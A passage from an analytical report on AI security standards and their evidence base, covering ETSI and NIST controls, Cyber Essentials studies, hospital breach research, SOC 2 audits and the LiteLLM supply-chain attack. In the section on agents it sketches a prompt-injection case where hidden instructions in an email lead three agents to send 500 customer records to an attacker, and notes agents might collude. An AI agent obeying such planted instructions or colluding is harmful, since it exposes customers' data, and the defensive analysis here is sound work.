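| All three: little detail on checking suppliers | A written justification for using a poorly documented or poorly secured model, and new evaluations of released models | Partly |
| ALTAI: inputs crafted to fool a model | A design that withstands adversarial attacks, with no required strength | Partly |
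| ALTAI: "state-of-the-art" data protection, undefined | "Proportionate protections" for confidential model weights, also undefined | No |
| NIST framework: "acceptable limits", undefined | Controls that fit the company's own risk tolerance | No |

The eight examples suggest that ETSI's standard does well where the older document left out a required action, such as publishing a reporting policy, but much less where the older document didn't specify how much is enough. Eight examples are too few to show what proportion of the gaps the standard closes.

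ETSI could hardly have set one pass mark for everyone, because its standard applies to both a retailer's email assistant and a hospital's diagnostic model. The draft standard prEN 18282 goes somewhat further with its provision on acceptance criteria, but each company would still choose its own pass mark.

Madhavan and colleagues want more prescriptive rules, but precise rules can also do harm. The tax standard required people to change their passwords at fixed intervals. An auditor could easily check this, but Stevens and colleagues note that such rules encourage people to write passwords down near their desks. The standard made organisations less secure than they might have been without it. AI security changes faster than password security, so a precise rule could become harmful sooner. Precise rules are safest where the measure they require works against many kinds of attack, as a limit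 on permissions does, or where somebody revises them often.

### NIST's control overlays

Standards bodies find it difficult to revise their standards often, as an American project shows. In a concept paper of 14 August 2025, NIST (2025) proposed overlays for AI. An overlay is a selection of controls from NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, with advice on applying them to one kind of system. The proposed overlays cover generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers.

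NIST first planned to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026, it released only a partial outline of the overlay for predictive AI, prepared for a workshop. In that outline, NIST (2026) moved the target for the first drafts to the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June, and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if it had the resources.

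June passed, and NIST does not appear to have issued any overlay since, even as a draft. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project page, still listed the January outline as the latest document on 2 December 2026, more than 15 months after the concept paper. The main change to the page was its name. An executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so future overlays will use the new term even for ordinary predictive software, such as a program that predicts when a pump will fail.

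The delay matters because the outline looks useful. NIST's method is to take each attack in its taxonomy of attacks on AI and find the controls that would counter it, which is much closer to a real test of coverage than counting vague phrases. One of its two example systems is almost identical to the screening company's product: it scans CVs, predicts which candidates will succeed and learns from later hiring decisions.

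The outline lists 11 sample controls and 48 more that NIST might add. Several would help against the fraudster with the 400 fake applicants by requiring the company to analyse the effects of a change before making it, keep records of where its data came from, and accept input only from trusted sources. The last control would not have stopped the fraudster, who used a trusted employer's account, but analysing the change might have revealed the sudden popularity of an invented training course.

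The outline offers little so far on how much is enough. Many controls in SP 800-53 contain blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities, and an overlay can recommend what to put in them. Of the 11 sample controls, NIST marked only the one on vulnerability scanning for such a recommendation and planned to add explanation to the other ten.

In the meantime, American companies can use SP 800-53 and the taxonomy, and a skilled security team could match attacks to controls itself. The overlays would help most at companies without such a team. But NIST assumes that an organisation already has a cybersecurity programme and the standard set of controls for a system of moderate importance, which a firm of 30 people may well lack.

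### Agents come last

NIST plans to publish the overlay for AI agents after all the others. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a browser or a company's email, with little supervision. The order makes sense if NIST wants to learn from simpler systems first, but companies already use agents widely, and agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Gekker and colleagues still list security standards for AI among the things the field has to establish, and rank them seventh among their priorities by cost-effectiveness. They want standards for agents to also cover whether an agent keeps to its task, which actions it may take, and how agents communicate with each other. They also mention the risk that several agents might collude.

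Limits on permissions may not be enough when several agents work together. Suppose the retailer replaces its email assistant with three agents. One reads incoming email, another looks up customer records, and a third sends replies. None of them can both open a record and send it out, so an auditor who checked them one by one might be satisfied. Then a customer's email arrives with hidden instructions. The reading agent asks for 500 other customers' records, the records agent supplies them because the request came from inside the system, and the third agent sends them to the attacker, all without any agent exceeding its permissions.

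ETSI's standard would help if the retailer treated the three agents as one system and assessed what they could do together. The retailer could then make the records agent check that each request concerns the customer who wrote the original email, and refuse the other 500. A standard for agents could require this check directly. NIST has planned for the problem by including groups of agents among its use cases, and *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* mentions community proposals for an agent version of NIST's risk framework. Until NIST publishes its agent overlay, which it hopes to finish in 2027, companies that want to follow its advice on agents must work out most of the details themselves.

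## Do organisations that adopt standards suffer fewer breaches?

The studies described here all come from conventional cybersecurity, because standards for AI security are too new to have much of a record. ETSI's standard is less than a year old and prEN 18282 is still a draft, whereas the hospital study discussed below used nine years of data.

Evidence from conventional security still matters for AI, because many attacks on AI systems begin with an ordinary weakness. The fraudster who poisoned the screening company's training data got in with a stolen password. This evidence is less useful for attacks that work through the model itself, such as prompt injection.

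### Five basic controls

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a good place to start, because it is short, specific and more than ten years old. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024), describes its origin. She heads industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), whose forerunner had investigated attacks on several large organisations. The attackers were capable but used fairly ordinary techniques, and the investigators judged that one or more of five controls would have stopped each attack from progressing. The scheme requires all five:

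| Control | What it does | What it could mean at the screening company |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls | Block unnecessary connections from the internet | Outsiders cannot connect to the server that holds applicants' records |
| Secure configuration | Removes unsafe default settings and unneeded services | Staff change the factory password on the machine that trains the model |
| User access control | Gives people only the access they need | Only a few engineers can open the training data |
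| Malware protection | Stops known malicious software and untrusted programs | An infected attachment does not run |
| Security update management | Installs fixes for known flaws | Staff promptly update the software that runs the model |

For the basic Cyber Essentials certificate, an organisation fills in a self-assessment, a board member signs it, and a certification body reviews it. Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent tests of the organisation's systems. Suppliers have needed a certificate for some government contracts since October 2014. Organisations held 54,678 live certificates in October 2025, according to a minister's written answer (Narayan, 2025, *Cybercrime*).

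### What the controls could stop

Such, Vidler and colleagues (2015), in *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness*, assessed the five controls on paper. They randomly chose 200 known software and hardware flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet, and judged whether the controls would protect a network against each one. The controls fully dealt with 131 flaws, partly dealt with 61 and failed against eight. Updates helped with the most flaws, 87.5%, while malware protection helped with only 10%.

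The researchers also interviewed four small firms, modelled their networks and checked which flaws applied to each. Across the four firms, the controls mitigated more than 99% of the flaws, though about a third were only partly mitigated. For nearly all the partly mitigated flaws on the full list, the firm had to wait for the software's maker to release a fix, and an attacker could get in before then.

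Such and colleagues also report that none of the attacks was mitigated without the controls. But their comparison was with a firm that had none of the five controls, and few real firms have none. Most of the 17 firms that answered their survey already had a firewall, and a little over half had some system for installing updates. Firms like these would gain less from certification than the study implies. In a follow-up study of 20 small and medium-sized firms, Such, Ciholas and colleagues (2019) found 137 flaws that applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these and partly mitigated 29%.

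These results show that the controls address many common flaws, but not how often attackers try to exploit those flaws or whether certified firms keep their software up to date. The 2015 study also left out insiders, targeted attacks and social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker).

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring outcomes by starting from real breaches. A security company gave the researchers reports on 50 incidents, 45 of which had enough detail to use. For each of the 45, the researchers drew a tree of the events that led to the damage and marked where a control could have interrupted them.

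In one of the incidents, attackers using the Black Basta ransomware got in through either a phishing email or a flaw in a Windows tool (the incident report was inconclusive). They then created user accounts, switched off the built-in antivirus program and spread through shared folders. Finally, they copied data out, encrypted files and shut down a server. Updates, malware protection and secure settings could have stopped them at the start. Access control could have prevented them from creating accounts, and a firewall could have blocked their remote connection.

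Badva and colleagues found that the five controls could have stopped most of the attacks early on. Once attackers were further inside, organisations often needed other measures that the scheme does not require, such as back-ups, logging and staff awareness. This is good evidence that the five controls are worth having. But the researchers judged with hindsight whether each control would have worked, and they studied only organisations that had suffered a breach. To measure how much a certificate reduces the risk, they would also have needed to know how many similar organisations had the controls and how many of those avoided a breach.

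### A comparison group without breach counts

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the government had commissioned from a research company. The evaluators surveyed 606 organisations that held or had previously held a certificate, and 516 that never had. They weighted the second group to match the first by size and UK nation, but could not match the groups in more detail.

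The evaluators decided not to count successful attacks, reasoning that breaches are infrequent at any one organisation and that victims may not want to disclose them. Instead, they asked about understanding, confidence and behaviour. Of the organisations that had used the scheme, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection against common threats, and 85% believed it had improved their understanding of the risks.

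These answers are weak evidence of better security. Organisations that had never held a certificate rated their understanding and confidence about as highly as certified organisations did. The evaluators attributed this to overconfidence, which may be right, but certified organisations can be overconfident too.

Some of the evaluation's accounts of what certification changed are more convincing. One large company said the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines at the end of their working life that nobody would otherwise have monitored. Since attackers often exploit old software, finding these machines probably made the company safer. The evaluation does not show how common such discoveries were.

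Asking each group how many attacks it had noticed would not have been enough. DSIT cites earlier research by Britain Thinks in which 50% of certified organisations said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of those that had never been certified. It is more likely that certified organisations notice more attacks, or differ in other ways such as size, than that certificates attract attackers. Any study that relies on organisations to report their own incidents has this problem, which tends to make good security look less effective than it is.

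### Where the 92% comes from

The government's main outcome figure comes from insurance claims. In October 2024, the cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said that organisations with Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without it. In the speech, published as *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, she said the government had long believed the scheme improved security and that "we can now prove that it does".

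According to Anne W, the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that organisations get with their certificate. IASME, the company that runs the scheme for the NCSC, says on its *Cyber Liability Insurance* page that an organisation qualifies if it is based in the UK, has a turnover below £20 million and certifies its whole business. The policy pays out no more than £25,000 in total. The figure is therefore limited evidence about large companies, and it counts insurance claims, not breaches.

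The comparison group is harder to identify. Anne W calls it "those without it" and gives neither the number of policies nor the number of claims. DSIT says an earlier version of the figure compared certified organisations with uncertified ones that had the same insurance policy. Comparing holders of the same policy is fairer than comparing certified firms with all others, but the two groups may still have had different reasons for holding it. Certified firms received the policy free, while the others presumably bought it, perhaps because they already expected trouble.

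The figure has also risen quickly. NCSC (2022) reported that certified small and medium-sized firms were 60% less likely to need to claim. The next year's review put the reduction in claims at 80%, and by October 2024 it was 92%. The basic set of controls stayed the same throughout, though the controls may have become more effective. A change in the comparison group could also explain the rise, as could chance if there were few claims. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the underlying numbers.

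The government cannot check the 92% figure against its own records. When asked how many organisations that reported incidents had already adopted the scheme, Narayan replied that the government knows which organisations are certified but not whether they reported an incident. He then cited the 92% figure as the reason for confidence in the controls.

### How much of the gap could be selection?

Careful firms may be more likely to get a certificate, and they would probably have fewer breaches even without one. This selection effect could be large because so few firms are certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. In DSIT's evaluation, the proportion was 0.2% among private businesses with fewer than ten staff.

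The same evaluation contains other signs of selection. About 26% of the scheme's users also used ISO/IEC 27001, compared with 11% of organisations that had never been certified. Users were more worried about a successful attack. When the evaluators asked users how far they would have adopted each control without the scheme, the average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Some users probably overstated this, but if the answers are even roughly right, certification itself changed little.

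Some evidence counts against a strong selection effect. The most common main reason for first getting a certificate, given by 35% of users, was that government contracts required it, and a firm that certifies to win a contract is not necessarily especially careful.

Selection alone could make certified firms look much safer. Suppose there are 10,000 certified firms and 10,000 uncertified firms, all with the same insurance, and the certificate has no effect on security. Each year, 1% of careful firms and 5% of careless firms suffer a breach and claim for it. If 9,000 of the certified firms are careful, they make 90 claims and the other 1,000 make 50, for a total of 140. If only 3,000 of the uncertified firms are careful, the total for that group is 30 + 350 = 380. The certified group would then make 63% fewer claims.

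Certified firms might also claim less often after a breach, because some may forget they have a free policy or prefer to claim on a larger one. The table shows what happens if they claim for only half their breaches. The last row also assumes a greater difference in care. In that row, 95% of certified firms and 20% of uncertified firms are careful, and the annual risk of a breach is 0.5% for careful firms and 8% for careless ones.

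| Assumption | Claims by certified firms | Claims by uncertified firms | Gap if the certificate does nothing | Share of breaches the certificate must prevent to produce a 92% gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups are equally careful | 380 | 380 | 0% | 92% |
| Certified firms are more careful | 140 | 380 | 63% | 78% |
| They are more careful and claim for only half their breaches | 70 | 380 | 82% | 57% |
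| They are much more careful and claim for only half their breaches | 44 | 650 | 93% | None |

Selection could therefore explain the whole 92%, but only under rather extreme assumptions. In the last row, a careless firm is 16 times as likely as a careful one to suffer a breach. The middle rows seem more plausible, and in those the certificate still prevents more than half of breaches. The reconstructed breaches also suggest that the controls stop many attacks. The scheme therefore probably reduces breaches, though by less than 92%, but the government has not proved that it does, despite what the minister said.

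Better evidence would not be very hard to collect. The insurer could publish the number of claims and policies in each group, broken down by firm size and industry. Researchers could follow the same firms before and after certification, which DSIT's evaluators considered but rejected in favour of a quicker method. They could also compare firms that certified only because a contract required it with similar firms whose contracts did not, which would largely remove the effect of choosing to certify.

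Some certified organisations suffer serious breaches. *Mind the security gap* (2023), a master's dissertation at the University of Strathclyde, notes high-profile attacks on British organisations that held a certificate at the time. A few such cases do not show that the scheme fails, since it was never meant to stop every attack, but they raise the question of whether the organisations actually had the controls in place.

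### The same tools in 5,000 hospitals

Researchers distinguish substantive adoption, in which an organisation builds a security practice into its daily work, from symbolic adoption, in which it takes up the practice mainly for show. An example of symbolic adoption would be a hospital that buys an intrusion detection system but doesn't train anyone to respond to its warnings.

Angst, Block and colleagues looked for this difference in American hospitals in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017). They combined data on hospitals' technology with public breach records from 2005 to 2013, and counted 938 breaches. The number of hospitals with complete data rose from 3,998 to 5,882. They measured each hospital's investment by the average number of security tools it had, out of ten that included firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and iris scanners.

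The researchers had to infer the type of adoption because nobody visited the hospitals to see how staff used the tools. They first used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time. The risk rose steeply in one group and stayed fairly flat after 2006 in the other. The model gave each hospital a probability of belonging to each group, such as an 80% chance of being in one of them.

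Next, they tested whether a hospital's characteristics predicted its group. They had predicted which hospitals would adopt security symbolically, based on theories about how organisations respond to outside pressure:

| Characteristic | Why it might lead to symbolic adoption | Was the hospital more likely to be in the rising-risk group? |
|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a small hospital system | Less money and less outside scrutiny | Yes |
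| Older | Habits formed in the age of paper records | Yes |
| Smaller | Less money and less outside scrutiny | Yes |
| Run for profit | Pressure for quick returns | Yes, with odds about 83 times as high, though this estimate is very imprecise |
| Teaching hospital | Puts education and research first | No, with odds about 85% lower |
| Religious | Puts its charitable mission first | Yes, with odds about twice as high |
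| Slow to take up new technology | Copies others in order to look respectable | Yes |

Six of the seven predictions were correct, so Angst and colleagues labelled the rising-risk group symbolic adopters and the other group substantive adopters. The labels are plausible but uncertain, since small, old hospitals may have had more breaches because of outdated computers or too few technical staff, even if they used their security tools as well as they could.

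### What the tools did

Hospitals with more security tools had more breaches, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Across all the hospitals, each additional tool was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and this association did not weaken over time.

These results do not show that firewalls cause breaches. Angst and colleagues suggest that hospitals with many tools may have more data worth stealing, or may attract hackers by publicising their defences. Better detection could also explain the results, since a hospital with an intrusion detection system is more likely to discover a breach. The researchers cite an estimate that organisations discover only one breach in ten. To check whether hospitals had bought tools in response to breaches, they compared tools in one year with breaches in another, and the results changed little.

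The difference between the two groups grew every year. For hospitals with an average number of tools, the model's estimate of the annual risk was higher among symbolic adopters by:

| Year | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.3 (not statistically significant) |
| 2006 | 1.5 |
| 2008 | 5.7 |
| 2010 | 13.9 |
| 2013 | 37.8 |

Angst and colleagues conclude that security investment is effective only for substantive adopters, but their figures do not support this very well. The published coefficients imply that by 2013, each additional tool was associated with about 72% higher odds of a breach among substantive adopters and 43% higher odds among symbolic adopters. The study does show that one group's overall risk rose much faster than the other's, but this is partly a result of the method, because the model used breach records to form the groups.

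The symbolic adopters, whose risk rose, must also have been a small group. Only 121 of the 5,882 hospitals (2.1%) had a recorded breach in 2013. If the model's estimates are consistent with this, symbolic adopters made up at most about 5% or 6% of hospitals, because a larger group with a risk of at least 37.8% would have had more breaches than were recorded nationwide. The study therefore does not show that most hospitals adopt security only symbolically.

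If the parent company of several hospitals had a breach, the researchers also recorded one for every hospital it owned. They argued that most hospitals use a shared index of their system's patients, so a breach in one place probably affects the rest. This is reasonable, but it means a few chains with repeated breaches could strongly influence the results.

### Why the benefits took time

Angst and colleagues had predicted that substantive adoption would take time to reduce breaches, because a hospital has to train its staff, connect the new tools to its existing systems and change its routines. Until then, the disruption may cause accidental breaches. The risk among substantive adopters rose from 2005 to 2006 and then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as a delay of at least a year.

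The explanation makes sense, but the evidence for the delay is weak. The study measured time from 2005, not from the date each hospital installed its tools, and some hospitals may have had firewalls for years by then. 2005 was also the first year the main public database listed breaches, and the researchers found only nine for that year, compared with 202 for 2006, so the apparent rise may simply reflect better records. Leaving out 2005 did not meaningfully change their main results, but it also removes most of the evidence for an early rise.

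HIPAA, the American health privacy law, requires all hospitals to have certain kinds of protection but largely lets them choose the technology. The study cannot show whether the law helped, because there were no exempt hospitals for comparison.

An earlier hospital study by Kwon and Johnson (2014) was more encouraging, finding that hospitals with more security resources had fewer incidents, as Angst and colleagues report. It also distinguished proactive from reactive investment, which may explain part of the disagreement. A hospital that buys encryption on its own initiative has probably thought about how to use it, while one that buys it just after a breach, or under pressure from a regulator, may mainly want to show that it has acted.

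The two studies also counted breaches differently. Kwon and Johnson found 234 hospitals with at least one breach between 2005 and 2010, while the later study found 515 for the same years, probably because it included breaches at parent companies. Their lists of tools also differed slightly. Because such choices can double the number of hospitals counted as breached, neither study can settle how much security investment helps.

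### Which standards have evidence behind them?

The evidence is better for short technical standards such as Cyber Essentials than for management-system standards such as ISO/IEC 27001. With a short technical standard, researchers can state which controls an adopter should have, check whether those controls would stop real attacks and, at least in principle, compare the insurance claims of adopters and non-adopters. This is much harder with a management-system standard, because two companies with the same certificate may have quite different defences, and a comparison of breach rates would average over them.

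In DSIT's evaluation, 42% of the 53 surveyed organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small and the organisations assessed themselves, but attackers regularly test these controls. A company can apparently have a certified process for managing risk without consistently applying basic controls.

The payment card industry's standard is more specific, so its effect should be easier to measure. However, companies that handle card payments normally have to follow it, which leaves few similar companies for comparison. Researchers could compare companies that fully comply with those that do not, but the fully compliant ones are probably better run in other ways too.

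An Oxford study, *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, is more pessimistic about security standards in general. It concludes that the value of complying with them cannot be measured scientifically or verifiably, and that this will change only if the parties involved work together openly. This seems too strong for Cyber Essentials, whose insurer already has much of the data that researchers would need, but it is fair for outsiders, who cannot measure the scheme's benefit from a single percentage.

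### What changes with AI

Basic controls should protect an AI company from many of the attacks they stop elsewhere. A thief who wants model weights can exploit an unpatched server just as a ransomware gang can. If the screening company had extended its access controls to its customers' accounts and required a second login step, the fraudster would have needed more than an employer's password to plant 400 fake applicants. But Cyber Essentials is designed to stop common attacks by people with limited skill, so its success against them is weak evidence that a frontier developer could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

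Prompt injection is a more basic problem because no software update fully fixes it. In the study by Such and colleagues, installing updates was the most useful control, and most of the flaws it could not fully deal with would disappear once the software's maker released a fix. A developer can train a model to resist known prompt injection attacks, but an attacker can reword them. An email assistant may therefore remain vulnerable even if the retailer installs every update on the day it appears.

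Recovery also depends on the type of attack. Back-ups, one of the additional measures that Badva and colleagues identified, let a company restore files that ransomware has encrypted. They also help against data poisoning if the company keeps an older, clean version of its model and discovers the poisoning in time. They don't help after someone steals a model's weights, because the thief still has a copy.

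Researchers judging AI standards in future will therefore need to record how much data is lost in each breach. With ETSI's limits on permissions, each successful attack on the retailer's email assistant might expose one customer's record instead of 500. If researchers counted only breaches, they could find no difference between retailers that followed the standard and those that did not, even though the first group had lost far less data. Neither the insurance figure nor the hospital studies included the amount lost.

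## Can a security certificate be trusted?

Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones makes sense only if the certified companies have the controls their certificates imply. Buyers who use certificates to choose between sellers also depend on this.

Much of the evidence about audits comes from conventional cybersecurity, website privacy seals and pollution control rather than from AI. It is relevant because AI companies buy the same kinds of reports as other software companies and pay for them in the same way.

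### How a company gets a report

Suppose a large employer asks the screening company for a SOC 2 report. The screening company decides which system the report will cover, describes it and lists the controls that protect it. It also picks from five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Then it chooses an accounting firm and agrees a fee.

The company also gives the auditor most of the evidence, including its policies, staff lists, system settings and records of who approved what. Many companies pay for compliance software, such as Vanta, that connects to their accounts and collects much of this evidence automatically. The auditor examines the evidence, asks questions and writes an opinion.

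For its *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described its evaluation platform, selected the criteria, identified the risks and stated its controls. The accounting firm Insight Assurance then gave an opinion on the description and the design of the controls. The audit covered the system that builds and releases METR's software, but not the developers' test environments or the controls of Amazon Web Services, which hosts the platform. METR reviews Amazon's own audit reports at least once a year, so a partner that relies on METR's report also relies on METR to have read those carefully.

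METR holds sensitive information about unreleased models, but its report covers only the security category and not confidentiality, although the two overlap because limits on access also protect secrets. The opinion applies to a single day, 1 August 2025, and the auditor signed it four and a half months later. It concludes that the controls were suitably designed, provided they operated effectively. None of this is improper, and the auditor states the limits clearly, including the possibility that people will make mistakes or get round the controls. But someone who saw only a "SOC 2" badge on a website would not learn about these limits.

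For a Type 2 report, the auditor normally tests the controls on a sample. Suppose the screening company granted access to its systems 500 times in a year, and the auditor checks 25 of these at random. If 50 of the 500 broke the company's rules, the auditor has about a 7% chance of missing all of them. If only 10 did, the chance is about 60%. Sampling is therefore likely to reveal widespread carelessness but can easily miss rare mistakes, even though an attacker may need only one.

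In an ISO/IEC 27001 audit, a certification body first reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year. National accreditation bodies check many of the certifiers, which gives buyers some extra protection. But the company still proposes the scope, chooses the certifier and pays for the audit.

That payment creates a conflict of interest. Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients that each pay €20,000 a year. It refuses to give ten of them a clean report, and those ten leave for a more lenient firm, along with ten others that fear they will be next. The firm loses €400,000 a year. Approving all ten would have cost it nothing unless somebody later discovered the problems. Many auditors will resist this pressure because they are honest or value their licence, but they have a financial incentive to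 approve every client.

### The attack on LiteLLM

LiteLLM makes a widely used gateway that lets developers reach more than 100 AI models through one interface. Its website described the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified", according to TechInformed, and it offered the reports to enterprise customers on request. LiteLLM had obtained both certifications through Delve, a compliance startup that two students founded after dropping out of MIT in 2023.

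The attack began with Trivy, a program that LiteLLM used to scan its software for security flaws. Trivy's maintainer, Aqua Security, said that on 19 March 2026 somebody used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of it. LiteLLM's build system, which automatically tests, packages and publishes new versions of its software, then ran a malicious copy of Trivy that could read LiteLLM's publishing credentials.

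On 24 March, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers began uploading two doctored versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers download packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the code searched for passwords, access keys and cloud credentials and sent them to an outside address. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the malware because a bug in it crashed his computer.

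Accounts of how the attack happened differ slightly. LiteLLM initially suspected that someone had taken over a maintainer's PyPI account, while Julie Bort reported in TechCrunch, in an article reprinted by StrictlyVC, that the malware came in through other software that LiteLLM relied on. LiteLLM later explained that the attackers used the scanner to steal the credentials and then published the packages themselves, which reconciles the two accounts. The company found no malicious code in its main source code.

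Accounts differ more on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, whereas PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more believable, because PyPI runs the index and that many downloads would hardly fit into 40 minutes. LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,500 to 2,000 times a minute. That makes at most 80,000 installations in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched a malicious version. LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed the package up to 16:00 UTC that day.

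Many users escaped because their systems requested a specific older version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, was safe for the same reason. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of installations took the newest version.

### What happened to Mercor

Mercor, a startup valued at $10 billion, hires contractors to help train AI models for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor confirmed that the attack had affected it, and Meta paused its work with the company, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a risk to the methods that AI companies use to train their models, as well as to personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic opened their own investigations.

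Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by late April, according to *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026). The breach allegedly exposed recorded job interviews, screenshots of workers' computers and facial biometric data, which workers cannot change as they would a stolen password. The Next Web reports that one lawsuit concerns more than 40,000 people. These people had dealt with Mercor, but they had no say in which gateway it used or who had audited the gateway's maker.

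LiteLLM's certificates may not have influenced Mercor's decision to use the software. Developers can install the package for free in seconds, and few are likely to ask for an audit report first.

### The accusations against Delve

The dispute over Delve had started before the attack. In *Delve*, DeepDelver accused the company of faking evidence and writing auditors' conclusions for audit firms that would "rubber stamp" them. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver is a group of anonymous former customers who worked from a leaked spreadsheet. They allege that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, including their grammatical errors, and that Delve supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place.

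In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, Oliver reports DeepDelver's claim that 321 of 322 public pages about Delve's customers listed the same controls. This is weak evidence of fraud, because all SOC 2 security reports address the same criteria and compliance software commonly comes with templates. The allegation that conclusions were written before the customer had done the work is far more damaging if true, because, as Oliver points out, it would mean somebody had fabricated the auditor's judgement.

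Delve denied the accusations on 20 March. It said that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue all final reports, and that customers may bring their own auditor or choose one from its network. The reply covers who signed the reports but not whether the auditors did their own testing. An auditor that gets most of its clients through one supplier also has a reason to keep that supplier happy, even if nobody fabricates anything.

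On 24 March, the day of the LiteLLM attack, Delve offered its customers free re-audits and independent penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. The startup accelerator Y Combinator later dropped Delve, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have published a finding against Delve or the auditors in its network, though one could be investigating without having announced it. The accusations therefore remain unproven. They also concern Delve's customers in general, so LiteLLM's own reports could have been sound even if the accusations are largely true.

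Hackers soon broke into the software company Vercel through an app made by a second Delve customer, Context AI, according to TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident*. Context AI confirmed that it had used Delve. This adds little to the case against Delve, because a few of its hundreds of customers would probably have had serious incidents in any year, whoever had audited them.

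The affair also matters for AI-specific certificates. Delve advertises on AWS's online marketplace that it helps customers follow ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's AI risk framework. A company that wants an AI certificate may therefore use the same supplier and much of the same evidence as it did for its SOC 2 report.

### Would a sound audit have caught the weakness?

LiteLLM's own explanation makes it doubtful that a proper audit would have prevented the attack, although people who connected the two stories online tended to assume it would have. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) names three contributing causes. Dholakia and Jaff are LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, so they know the system well but also have a reputation to protect. The middle column below is an estimate of what a competent general auditor would have done.

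| Weakness | What a sound audit would probably have done | What would have helped more |
|---|---|---|
| Every step of the build process ran in one shared environment | Examined this only if the build system was in scope and the company had listed separation as a control | Separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing |
| Long-lasting publishing credentials were available to every step | Asked how the company stored and replaced its credentials, and perhaps accepted a rule to replace them every 90 days | Credentials that expire soon after each release |
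| The build system did not fix which version of Trivy it used | Counted the scanner as a point in the company's favour | Allowing only a version that staff had already checked |

The last row is the most awkward for auditors, because this attack would have failed if LiteLLM had run no security scanner, but the company would have looked worse in an audit. A rule to replace credentials every 90 days would not have helped much, because only five days passed between the malicious Trivy releases and the malicious LiteLLM packages.

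An auditor could have raised the problem under the SOC 2 criterion on managing outside suppliers. But a company's list of suppliers usually comes from its contracts and invoices, so it may not include a free scanner that an engineer added. A sound audit would probably have missed the weakness, although a curious auditor with experience of build systems might have found it.

A narrower technical check would have had a much better chance. LiteLLM has since added zizmor, a tool that flags leaked credentials and software that isn't pinned to a specific version, and PyPI recommends it to other developers. PyPI also suggests that users refuse any package release less than three days old, which would have protected them from both malicious versions of LiteLLM. Urgent security fixes would need an exception.

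A fabricated audit is still harmful. It persuades customers to stop asking about security, but finds none of the widespread carelessness that a sound audit can detect, as the sampling example shows. LiteLLM's customers had reason to be angry if its audit reports were worthless, even if genuine reports would not have stopped this attack.

LiteLLM's later experience fits this view. On 30 March, Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced that the company would repeat its SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits with Vanta's help. The new SOC 2 Type 2 report was ready on 8 September, and LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* credits an independent auditor without naming the firm. LiteLLM's list of announcements (2026) records another compromised release, version 1.107.0, on 21 October. The audit report covered past months, so it could not have ruled this out. In November, LiteLLM announced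 that Trail of Bits, which specialises in finding technical flaws, had helped to strengthen its software.

### When careless companies want the badge most

One case cannot show whether certificates generally go to careful companies. Benjamin Edelman, then at Harvard Business School, tested this for website privacy seals in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011). TRUSTe sold a seal that websites could display to show that they followed its privacy rules. From a list of more than 500,000 websites, Edelman compared those with the seal to the rest, using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, which tested sites for problems such as spam and malicious downloads.

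SiteAdvisor marked 5.4% of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites it tested. Seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious, though about 95% of certified sites passed. Edelman explains this as a worse form of the used-car problem. If a certifier checks little, a dishonest site can get the seal as easily as an honest one, and it gains more from the seal because it has more suspicion to overcome.

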